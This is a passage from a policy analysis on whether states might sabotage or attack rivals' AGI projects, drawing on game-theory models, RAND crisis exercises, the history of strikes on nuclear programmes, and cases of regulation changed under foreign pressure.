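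Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, were less alarmed and judged the probability of preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. They also found that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Their analysis identified the factors that raise or lower the pressure for preventive war and used three scenarios to examine how that pressure might lead to fighting.

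Fearon's model may explain the difference. A state that wants to prevent a monopoly has to attack based on a forecast of what AGI will be able to do, and its opponent may be at least as strong. A state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose. It will also suffer fewer losses in an attack if AGI has given it better weapons.

If the holder of a monopoly is the likelier attacker, countries trying to catch up with an established leader may have more reason to feel constrained by the risk of intervention than the leader does. The United States could threaten intervention against China, or against a smaller power that wanted its own AGI, although MAIM is usually discussed as a Chinese threat to a leading American project.

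The estimate also depends on what leaders believe. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, inferred from *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (the new title of Burdette and Demelash's work) that if the risk of attack is greatest when leaders are convinced that AI will be enormously powerful, explaining its potential to them could make war more likely. But it could also make them take safety rules more seriously, so this is not a good reason to keep them ignorant.

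### Mutual sabotage as a game

Two governments can have reason to sabotage each other's AI projects even when both would be better off if neither did. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. In the model, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but when they play only once, the equilibrium is for both to sabotage.

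The following payoffs are illustrative and do not come from Root. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the United States and the second is the payoff for China.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States sabotages | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 5 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from cooperation. The United States therefore does better by sabotaging whatever China does, and the same reasoning applies to China. Both sabotage and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

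In textbook accounts of this game, repetition often makes cooperation more likely, because a player who cheats in one round can expect punishment in later ones. Suppose that later rounds together count 4 times as much as the present one, and that one act of sabotage ends cooperation permanently. Continued cooperation is worth 3 now plus 4 times 3 later, or 15. Sabotage is worth 5 now plus 4 times 1 later, or 9, so both governments should cooperate.

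In Root's later models, by contrast, repeated play makes competition and instability worse, as do "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. The illustration shows how such weapons could undo the benefit of repetition. Suppose one act of sabotage has an even chance of giving the saboteur a permanent lead, worth 5 in every later round. Sabotage is then worth 5 now, plus an even chance of 20 or 4 later, for an expected total of 17. That is more than the 15 from cooperation, because half the time the victim could never punish the sabotage.

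Cooperation becomes possible again in Root's final model, which adds dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse of AI, its spread to more actors, or systems that do not do what their makers intended. Both governments then have something to lose from continuing the contest. The result depends on the payoffs the modeller chooses, and it does not show whether Chinese and American leaders see their situation this way. But it suggests that evidence of shared danger might do more to prevent sabotage than the prospect of a long relationship.

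Governments might also race without considering sabotage. In another RAND model, governments decide whether to accelerate AGI development by weighing the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks, and competitive pressure alone can be enough to make a government speed up.

### Restraint and resilience

Patell and Guest consider how the United States might reduce a rival's motive to attack by persuading it that an attack is unnecessary. The rival might fear what they call "trampling", the use of a decisive AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. Besides war, they worry that a government that fears trampling may develop and deploy its own AI more recklessly.

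Patell and Guest explain that sunk costs, which a state pays in advance and cannot recover whatever it does later, are a poor signal of restraint. Suppose that a restrained American government expects powerful AI to bring it 20, while one that plans to dominate its rivals expects 50. Either would pay 10 to be left alone, so Beijing could not learn the government's plans from the payment. If Beijing demanded 30, only the government that planned to dominate would pay.

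A better promise would penalize the United States only if it broke its word, but the penalty would also have to remain effective after the shift in power. An agreement that relies on the threat of Chinese sanctions might hold today but fail once AI had made the American economy immune to them. Arrangements made before the shift might last longer, for example if they helped China protect its nuclear forces or gave other states a share of control that Washington could not easily take back. Unlike speeches about peaceful intentions, such arrangements would require the United States to give something up, and some would reduce the advantage that made the project attractive.

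In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become more resilient by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy tries neither to win the AI race nor to slow it. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when a state that could ride out a first strike and still respond had less reason to fire early.

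This conflicts with Hendrycks and Khoja's advice that governments avoid protecting AI projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Under MAIM, each side feels safer because it can still disable the other's project. A programme to harden American data centres might convince Beijing that it would soon be unable to interfere, and so encourage it to attack while it still could.

The effect of resilience depends on what a government protects. Defences against a rival's future AI weapons reduce the power the rival could gain, which makes a preventive attack less necessary. Stronger protection for a country's own AI project does not reassure the rival and may frighten it. If China could withstand American AI superiority, it would have less reason to sabotage an American project. American resilience mainly reduces the American motive to attack China, although it also leaves any saboteur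 with less to gain.

### Crisis exercises

There hasn't been an AGI crisis, so researchers study how governments might respond to one by asking people to act it out. One of the older exercises is Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and technology companies in a race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. It reports that races were destabilising, that corporate and national interests were hard to align, and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

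Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that players who believed their country was falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and that the game's developers have become more worried about this over time. Burdette and Demelash thought a war of this kind less likely than one fought to preserve a monopoly. Both findings can be right, because the game puts players in a race from the start and they lose nothing when their imaginary country goes to war.

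MIRI describes a different pattern in two other tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed progress on both sides but did not halt it. The writer had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, but warned that the sample was limited. If real sabotage worked like this, it would repeatedly slow AI projects but would not deter them.

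RAND's Day After AGI series examines more closely how American officials might reason. Each exercise lasts about two hours and simulates a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. Facilitators present a crisis, and the participants recommend a response. Girven, writing for the RAND team in its first year of exercises, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that its AGI centre has run hundreds of simulations.

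Two Moonshots, a scenario that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times in *Infinite Potential*, is the closest to the question of preventive action. In it, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. An American company then announces that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support.

Participants disagreed about how the United States should respond. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal procedures. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Others were more concerned about AI's danger to humanity and would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

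The threat of Chinese sabotage was not the main influence on American policy in this scenario. Participants often recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations to help American laboratories, although China had not punished the United States for any rule. The exercise is therefore a clear example of competitive pressure. It also gave the United States the role of a state that might intervene against someone else's project, and participants considered steps that could have made relations with China less stable.

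*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of another scenario in the series, Robot Insurgency, in which the recommended response depended on whom participants blamed. This matters for sabotage because a covert attack on an AI project could look like an accident, a criminal act or a failure of the AI itself. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter without anyone identifying the saboteur. Even if that is so, a government must decide whom to blame before it retaliates, and it may retaliate against the wrong country.

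*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The 119 participants included senior government officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members, with 15 to 20 participants in each session. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, so the exercises did not test how a European government would react to a threat from a rival state.

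Role-play is good at showing what officials are likely to argue about and what information they will lack. In Two Moonshots, participants needed to know whether claims about AGI were true and how long any advantage would last, and their advice depended on their answers. If real officials are equally unsure, technical assessments could strongly influence whether they choose a confrontation.

The games cannot show how often governments would choose sabotage. Designers select the crisis and decide how urgent it is, and players know that nobody will die or lose office because of their decision. A two-hour game leaves little time for the lobbying, legal advice and quarrels between departments that shape real policy. Girven says the purpose of RAND's exercises is preparedness, not prediction. In the Day After AGI scenarios, all the participants represent the American side, so even a unanimous result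 would not reveal whether Beijing would attack an American project or back down when threatened.

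## Statistical evidence from nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear history shows what governments did about a rival's bomb, whereas crisis exercises show what players think they would do about a rival's AI project. Many states have considered a nuclear weapons programme knowing that others might sanction, sabotage or bomb it. The outcomes are unusually clear, because a state either acquires the weapon or does not. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although many more could have built them.

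Governments seeking nuclear weapons faced threats from allies as well as enemies. The United States, for example, tried to stop both from getting them, using tools that included alliances, troop deployments, sanctions and civilian nuclear cooperation (Bell 2023).

In all these cases, the government under threat might have been building a weapon. The nearest AI equivalent is a national project to build very powerful AI. The nuclear evidence is therefore more relevant to preventive action against such a project than to retaliation for an export control or a safety law.

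### When states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, assembled the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Their statistical tests supported their hypotheses that an attack was more likely if the two states had fought before, if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if the two governments' foreign policy interests diverged.

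For past violent conflict, the estimated coefficient, which is not a probability, was 2.845 (standard error 1.006). If past conflict made no difference, chance would produce a result this strong only about once in 200 tries. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. In 2020 Fox and colleagues obtained the same figures from the original data and code, but this does not show whether a different statistical model would give the same answer.

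Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes the history behind such statistics. British commandos failed to destroy a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, Allied aircraft bombed it the next year, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying its heavy water away in 1944. Iran damaged Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1980, Israel destroyed it in 1981, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr. India planned a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. Every state attacked before it had nuclear weapons was a non-democracy, although several democracies also built or considered building the bomb.

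Most surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported in the study's 2009 working paper that neither the prospect of a military response nor international condemnation deterred states from attacking nuclear facilities. Yet Fuhrmann's history describes several governments that held back for these reasons. The United States decided against bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because of the likely military consequences. Indian officials feared condemnation, and George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because he expected a severe political reaction.

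The two findings may be compatible, because the dataset also includes attacks that leaders seriously considered but did not carry out. Fear of retaliation could stop governments from carrying out many of these plans but have little effect on whether they make them. If a state has a threatening project, its ability to retaliate may therefore prevent an attack, but probably won't stop its rivals from preparing one.

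### What attacks achieve

In 2011 Kreps and Fuhrmann examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 to see whether they delayed the target's progress towards a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less successful, either because the operation failed or because the attacker did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, some Iraqi facilities survived because the United States did not know about them.

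The peacetime finding rests on very few cases. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, January 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Osiraq and on Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007. Both were favourable targets, because each country had one main facility whose loss would hold up the whole programme, and neither country was close to a weapon. Attacks have delayed programmes most when the danger was still distant, which is also when they are hardest to justify under international law.

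Even the benefit of the Osiraq raid is disputed. It destroyed the reactor, and France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. But later research in Iraqi sources found that the raid also prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, though by a slower and more difficult technical route. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, this effort was far more focused and determined than what came before, and Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability when the 1991 war interrupted it. The net delay is uncertain because nobody can observe how fast Iraq would have moved with Osiraq intact, but the raid seems to have strengthened the government's commitment to the programme.

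Fuhrmann and Kreps thought in 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than media coverage suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly in a war. In 2024 the two states exchanged direct strikes, which began the kind of violent history that is an important predictor of attack in the statistical model. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed those at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Israel's attack therefore does not contradict the model, but it shows that a forecast can quickly become outdated.

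Their doubts about what bombing could achieve have held up better. They had warned that Iran's facilities were dispersed, that some might be secret, and that its scientists could rebuild fairly quickly. In July 2025 the Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the programme back by one to two years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that when the attacks began, Iran had held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could not confirm where the material was. The attacks damaged the known plants but left other governments less sure of what remained. The United States and Iran were at war in 2026, so the 2025 estimates no longer describe the programme's condition, but the first attacks clearly had not settled the dispute.

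### Threats that work before a programme starts

Economic sanctions look even less effective than bombing if one counts only the sanctions that governments imposed. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Nicholas Miller's book on American policy, Matthew Fuhrmann notes that US sanctions stopped an existing nuclear programme in only three of the 22 cases Miller studied (about 14 per cent).

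Miller (2014) argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that this count leaves out most of the successes because they are states that never started a programme. This is the selection effect that Drezner found in trade disputes. Miller tested for it using a change in American law in the late 1970s, when Congress required sanctions against states that took certain steps towards a bomb. The change made the threat of sanctions much more believable. If the threat worked, it should have changed the behaviour of states that depended on the United States and had little effect on others.

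| | Before the threat was credible | After the threat was credible |
|---|---|---|
| States dependent on the United States | Some start programmes | Very few start programmes |
| States with little dependence | Some start programmes | Some still start, and sanctions rarely stop them |

Miller measured dependence on the United States by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops, using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. After the late 1970s, dependent states were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and only insulated, inward-looking governments did so. The comparison with the earlier period matters because America's friends might have wanted the bomb less all along. If that were the whole explanation, dependent states should have been less likely to pursue it in both periods. According to Brown University's 2014 profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a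 dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since.

Imposed sanctions sometimes worked. According to the theory, this can happen when a government has underestimated how likely or severe they would be. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before the new laws and did not expect punishment. Iraq and Iran expected milder penalties than the broad international sanctions they received, though Iran backed down only temporarily.

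The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, also began to restrict sales of nuclear technology in the 1970s, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had come into force in 1970. Miller found the same pattern after accounting for which states had ratified the treaty, but Fuhrmann suspects that the comparison between periods may still reflect some of the treaty's influence. Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, argues that the book neglects the Soviet Union, which cooperated with the United States to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. These other possible causes make it hard to say how much of the decline American sanctions caused. They explain less well why dependent states in particular became more cautious, unless those states also relied most on Western suppliers.

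A lack of sanctions can also have more than one explanation. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) observes that the United States has not had to sanction a partner government for pursuing nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998, though it also reports active discussion of them in South Korea. Partners may have feared sanctions, or American protection may have left them with little reason to seek nuclear weapons.

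A threat also has to include a believable promise not to punish a state that complies, as Miller argues in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its leader. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 despite evidence that Iran was keeping to its nuclear agreement. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese threat to cut off minerals. American officials have no reason to weaken a chip rule if they expect Beijing to restrict supplies anyway.

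Miller's results are the best statistical evidence that threats can stop a strategic programme before it begins. But the threats came from the United States and worked on states that relied on it, often for their defence. The results show that dependence can make a government hold back under pressure from a protector, but not that a rival could exploit dependence as successfully.

### Rivals, protectors and hiding

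*The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) argues that a state acquires nuclear weapons only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if it faces a grave threat and has no reliable ally to protect it. It has the opportunity if it is strong enough relative to its adversaries, because a weak state may provoke a preventive attack before the weapon is ready.

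Debs and Monteiro conclude in *Nuclear Politics*, which covers sixteen countries, that protected states do not want nuclear weapons and that weak, unprotected states cannot get them. If they are right, the risk of attack stops some programmes without an attack taking place, but only in weak states. A strong state can go ahead because attacking it would be too damaging for the attacker.

A firm security guarantee from an ally removes a state's reason to build a bomb, but an ally that tolerates a nuclear weapons programme can shield it from other states. In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), Vipin Narang calls pursuing a bomb under such protection "sheltered pursuit", and gives Israel, Pakistan and North Korea as examples. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and gave less priority to stopping its nuclear programme. States without such protection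 may hide their work instead. Narang also describes "sprinters", which build the bomb openly and as fast as they can, and "hedgers", which assemble the means to build one and put off the decision.

Narang's categories help to explain why a threat can alter a programme without ending it. A government that fears attack may bury its facilities, split them up or slow the visible work. An observer who looks only at whether the state eventually gets the bomb will miss these changes, even though they may delay the programme by years.

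### Taiwan and China

Taiwan had a strong motive to build a bomb after China tested one in 1964, but it also relied heavily on the United States. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, uses Taiwan to show that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way if the government depends on the United States and has underestimated the risk of being sanctioned.

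Taiwan ended its nuclear weapons programme in stages. Under American pressure, its government promised in 1976 not to extract plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, from spent reactor fuel. Secret work resumed in the 1980s. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, which then forced Taiwan to close the research reactor at the centre of the programme. American pressure at first drove part of the programme into hiding, and ended it only when the United States had both leverage and an informant inside the programme.

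The bargain left Taiwan's civilian nuclear industry in place. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes a later cooperation agreement with the United States that required Taiwan to commit to not making nuclear fuel. Taiwan could give up the most dangerous activity and still get electricity from reactors.

China had no comparable dependence on the United States. In the early 1960s, John F. Kennedy seriously considered military action against China's nuclear programme. According to Fuhrmann, the options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants on the mainland. The United States chose not to attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during a border crisis in 1969, even though China already had nuclear weapons.

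Both episodes fit the statistical work on attacks, since China was an authoritarian state that had fought the United States in Korea and was fighting the Soviet Union on its border. They also fit Debs and Monteiro's theory, since attacking such a large country would have meant heavy losses. Debs and Monteiro group China and Taiwan together as states with loose alliances, so merely having an ally cannot explain why their programmes ended so differently. Taiwan's ally opposed its programme and could punish it severely, whereas China could continue after its alliance with Moscow broke down.

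The Chinese case is weaker evidence about how governments respond to threats, because Kennedy and his advisers discussed their options in private and Beijing could not have responded to a plan it did not know about. The episode mainly shows why a powerful state may decide against a strike that it has good reason to want.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that open war between the United States and China over an AI project is unlikely. Nearly all of those attacks hit states without nuclear weapons. *Unfair Fights*, a study of preventive conflict over new nuclear programmes, finds that such conflict is more likely when one side is much stronger than the other at the outset, and that a rising state's approach to parity is not especially dangerous. A smaller country with an ambitious AI project and no protector would resemble the past targets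 more closely than either superpower does. An American attack on a Chinese project also looks somewhat more likely than the reverse, because all the strikes on states without nuclear weapons hit non-democracies. Democracies have been targeted too, however, as when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant during the 1991 Gulf War, although they missed.

Covert sabotage is harder to judge from this evidence, because researchers may never learn about an attack that looked like an ordinary fault. The nuclear datasets are therefore a better guide to air strikes than to the lower rungs of the escalation ladder in MAIM.

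Data centres are easier to find than an underground enrichment plant, even if it is no easier to find out what they contain. But Osiraq and al-Kibar were attractive targets because each was a single vulnerable facility, whereas a leading AI power has many data centres. The closest equivalent in AI is one of the few factories that make advanced chips. Those factories supply most of the world, so an attacker might harm its own AI industry as much as its rival's.

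Miller's findings apply less well to frontier AI because private companies develop it. His theory concerns leaders who consider the risk of sanctions before they start a programme, and in the nuclear cases those leaders controlled the programme. Companies began the main American AI projects for commercial reasons, so the US government never faced a decision about whether to start that a foreign threat could have influenced. It could still face one if it considered merging the companies into a state project. Until then, a foreign threat is more likely to affect how the government regulates AI than whether companies develop it.

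Civilian value makes stopping even harder, although it did not protect Osiraq, officially a civilian reactor under international safeguards, or Bushehr, which West German firms were helping to build to generate electricity, from attack. Taiwan could separate reactors from fuel-making, but AI has no equally clean division. The same chips can run a medical model and a military one, and a method that improves one may improve the other. A government that accepted limits strict enough to reassure a rival would probably lose commercial benefits too, so it has more reason to resist than Taiwan had.

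How much a delay matters depends on how fast the technology is advancing. Iraq's programme had ten years to recover between the Osiraq raid and the Gulf War, so a setback of one or two years may look small. In AI, the same setback could put a developer several generations of models behind. If a programme moved fast, a rival would also have less time to agree on sanctions with other states and see whether they were working. The finding that attacks cause only modest delays still applies to AI, but it may be less reassuring for AI projects than it was for nuclear ones.

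Bombing cannot remove what a country's scientists know, and Iran's ability to rebuild its nuclear programme depends heavily on that knowledge. AI knowledge would be at least as hard to destroy, since researchers publish methods and developers keep copies of their models. An attacker could do the most lasting damage by destroying chips. A state that lost many of them might still be able to use its existing models but not train much stronger ones, and it would have good reason to put the replacements somewhere safer.

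## Case studies of regulation and defence policy under foreign pressure

Most AI rules are more like a tax or an environmental law than a nuclear weapons programme. Governments have also faced foreign threats over ordinary laws, and a few of these disputes left enough evidence to apply the five tests for whether a government held back because of foreign pressure or for other reasons.

### The EU's charge on foreign flights

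In January 2012 the European Union extended its emissions trading system to aviation. Airlines would have to surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide from flights into, out of or within the EU, whichever country the airline came from. The charge applied to the whole journey, so an airline flying from Beijing to Paris would need allowances for what it emitted over China and Russia. Opponents argued that this violated each state's exclusive sovereignty over its own airspace, as HFW's *EU ETS update* (2013) explains. A group of American airlines had challenged the scheme in court and lost in 2011, according to Transport & Environment's *Is China dictating Europe’s climate policy?*

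Foreign governments threatened to retaliate over the EU's aviation emissions trading scheme. FlightGlobal reported that the United States and 23 other countries, including China, India and Russia, objected that it violated their sovereignty, and that opponents meeting in Moscow in February 2012 agreed to coordinate any action against European airlines. Russia said it might stop those airlines from flying over Siberia. China barred its airlines from paying (World of Aviation, *EU to suspend aviation ETS scheme*, 2012), and Chinese airlines froze Airbus orders worth some $14 billion.

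On 11 September 2012, Airbus executives met representatives of Britain, France, Germany and Spain, the countries where the company builds its aircraft. Afterwards the British business minister, Michael Fallon, called China's threat to cancel orders a "clear and present danger" to Airbus's order list, according to VoxEU's *Should EU suspend its airline emissions charge*. The ministers agreed to push for a worldwide solution through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. On 12 November, the European Commission announced that it would "stop the clock" for a year on its emissions charge for flights between the EU and the rest of the world.

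The EU kept the charge on flights within Europe, and Reed Smith's *Up in the Air* (2012) told airlines that they still had to comply in full on those routes. Sandbag's *Aviation and the EU ETS* (2016) put the emissions still covered at 86 million tonnes, about 11 per cent of the world total for aviation. The full scheme was due to return if ICAO made no progress in 2013, but the EU prolonged the exemption in 2014 and again in 2017. In 2016, ICAO's members agreed on a global scheme under which airlines offset some of their emissions.

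The European Commission described the suspension as "a gesture of good faith" after an encouraging meeting of the ICAO Council on 9 November. This is plausible, since the EU had always said it preferred a global scheme. But four days after the announcement, the president of Airbus wrote to the head of China's aviation authority that the company had been "very active" in supporting China's preference for a global approach. Airbus had aircraft to sell and may have exaggerated its influence, but the letter shows that it wanted Beijing to credit it with lobbying for the change.

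The timing suggests that foreign pressure had some effect. AIN's *Europe Halts International ETS Implementation* (2012) reported that on 9 November the ICAO Council had agreed only to press ahead with its work. The EU could have continued to charge foreign flights until there was a deal. Instead, it gave up its best bargaining tool at the start of the negotiation, five months before airlines had to surrender their first allowances. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to China, because the United States and other friendly governments also opposed the scheme.

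### Canada's digital services tax

Canada's digital services tax was a 3 per cent levy on revenue that large technology companies, most of them American, earned from Canadian users. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. A few days earlier, President Trump announced that he was "terminating ALL discussions on Trade with Canada" because of the tax (The Nightly, *Canada rescinds Digital Services Tax after Trump cuts off US trade talks*, 2025). Canada withdrew the tax on 29 June, hours before it was due to take effect (Reuters, *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance stalled trade talks with US*, 2025).

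The Canadian government announced in *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (Department of Finance Canada, 2025) that it was rescinding the tax to support talks on a new economic and security partnership with the United States. Domestic causes poorly explain the timing, since the tax had been law for a year and the government dropped it within days of the threat. This case therefore meets all five tests more clearly than any of the others.

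But the pressure came from the United States, Canada's military ally, which buys about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports and could therefore threaten losses that Canada could not quickly make up. No rival of Canada has comparable leverage over it. Rivals have more reasons to make threats, but a threat works only if the target is exposed to it, and states are often most exposed to their friends. A government may therefore find it easier to defy a hostile state with which it trades very little than an ally that buys most of its exports.

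Canada did not get much in return. Trade talks resumed with a target date of 21 July, but the date passed without a deal, and on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 per cent. Meanwhile, the minister of finance had committed to repealing the tax retroactively in *Letter from Minister of Finance and National Revenue François-Philippe Champagne*, which was addressed to companies that had already paid it. Miller argues in the context of nuclear sanctions that a threat should come with a believable promise not to punish a state that complies. This suggests that the outcome for Canada will make the next American threat less persuasive, though the threat may still succeed if Canada has no better option.

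### South Korea's missile defence

South Korea did not give in to much heavier pressure. In July 2016 it agreed to host THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, as protection against North Korea. China objected that the system's radar could reach into the Chinese mainland.

Isolated reports of Chinese retaliation began in August 2016, and reports peaked in March and April 2017, according to The Asan Forum's *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute*. Lotte, a South Korean conglomerate that had provided land for the THAAD system, lost the most. Chinese authorities closed about 90 per cent of its supermarkets in China, citing fire safety. China also cut group tourism and restricted South Korean entertainment. Beijing denied responsibility throughout. Sales by the carmakers Hyundai and Kia fell by 47 per cent in the first half of 2017, which CSDS (2023), a Brussels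 research centre, attributed to boycotts that the Chinese government instigated. The Diplomat (2019) was less sure, because the carmakers might have struggled in China anyway.

Forecasts of the total damage differed widely. The Hyundai Research Institute expected South Korea to lose 8.5 trillion won ($7.5 billion) in 2017, or 0.5 per cent of GDP, and China to lose 1.1 trillion won, or 0.01 per cent of its GDP, according to Customs Today's *South Korea, China to be affected by THAAD fallout*. AsiaNews' *Beijing retaliates against South Korea’s economy over THAAD* reported another institute's worst-case forecast of 17 trillion won. The National Assembly's Budget Office later estimated that tourism alone had lost 7.5 trillion won between January and September, according to The Korea Times' *Damage from China's ban on South Korean tours estimated at 7.5 tln*.

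*Deny, Deflect, Deter* (Reynolds and Goodman, 2023), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives reasons to prefer the lower figures. Some tourism estimates left out visitors from outside China. In March 2017, the number of Chinese tourists on the island of Jeju fell by 46 per cent, but so many South Koreans went there that total arrivals increased. South Korea's exports to China grew by about 14 per cent that year, because Beijing mostly spared the components that Chinese factories needed. The Bank of Korea put the cost to economic growth at 0.4 per cent, compared with its earlier forecast of 0.2 per cent (*THAAD may lead to $7.5b economic loss in 2017*, China Daily, 2017).

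The THAAD system was fully in place by autumn 2017. On 30 October, South Korea's new government said it would not deploy more THAAD batteries, join an American regional missile defence network, or form a trilateral military alliance with the United States and Japan. These positions became known as the "three noes". Relations with China then began to recover.

Analysts disagree about whether the noes were a real concession. The Diplomat argued in 2019 that they mattered little. The government had no known plan to do any of the three things, so it may have described its existing policy in words that allowed Beijing to end the dispute. The next president, Yoon Suk Yeol, did not consider himself bound by them. In August 2023 he agreed to much closer security cooperation with the United States and Japan, though not to a formal alliance. But he never acquired the additional THAAD battery he had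 campaigned on acquiring. China's retaliation, the expense, and opposition from people who would have lived near the battery may each have contributed to that decision.

China clearly failed to prevent the deployment, but South Korea and other governments also learned what a similar decision might cost them.

### Finland's "night frost"

Soviet pressure helped bring down the Finnish government that took office in late August 1958. In that year's election, the communist-led SKDL won more votes and seats than any other party, but the other parties left it out of the new coalition. The coalition, led by the Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm, held 137 of the 200 seats in parliament. The CIA estimate *Soviet Pressure on Finland*, written in October 1958, described the government as the most conservative and nationalist since 1945 and judged that it had caused "considerable distress in Moscow".

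The Soviet Union recalled its ambassador, according to Country Studies. *Finland's Troubles*, a newspaper article of the time (Papers Past), reported that trade negotiations had also stalled without explanation. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that a "night frost" had settled on relations. In early December the Agrarian Party withdrew its ministers because, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, it thought that Fagerholm's government could no longer maintain good relations with Moscow. The government resigned on 4 December.

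Domestic politics also played a part. The government faced a large budget deficit and rising unemployment, and the newspaper thought that a sounder economy could have withstood the Soviet campaign. The Agrarian president, Urho Kekkonen, had beaten Fagerholm by only two votes in the 1956 presidential election. *Suomalaisia historiantulkintoja vuoden 1958 ns. yöpakkaskriisistä*, Häikiö's review of how Finns have interpreted the crisis, quotes the Agrarian politician Johannes Virolainen, who concluded that its root cause was the country's deep internal division. Virolainen had been foreign minister in the cabinet that his party abandoned, so he had a reason to play down the Soviet role. Both accounts can be partly right, because Moscow needed a Finnish party willing to leave the coalition.

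Moscow objected to who held power in Finland, whereas foreign governments in the other cases objected to a particular measure. The effects also lasted longer in Finland, where the Social Democrats stayed out of government until 1966. Once Finnish politicians had learned which coalitions Moscow would accept, they could avoid another crisis by not proposing the others. This is the strong form of constraint, and Finland was unusually vulnerable to it as a small country that had lost two wars to its neighbour within the previous twenty years.

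### What research on regulatory chill adds

Companies can put governments under similar pressure. According to *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World* (Tienhaara, 2017), more than 3,000 investment treaties let foreign investors seek compensation from a government at an international tribunal for a rule that harms their business. "Regulatory chill" means that governments weaken, delay or avoid rules because they fear such claims.

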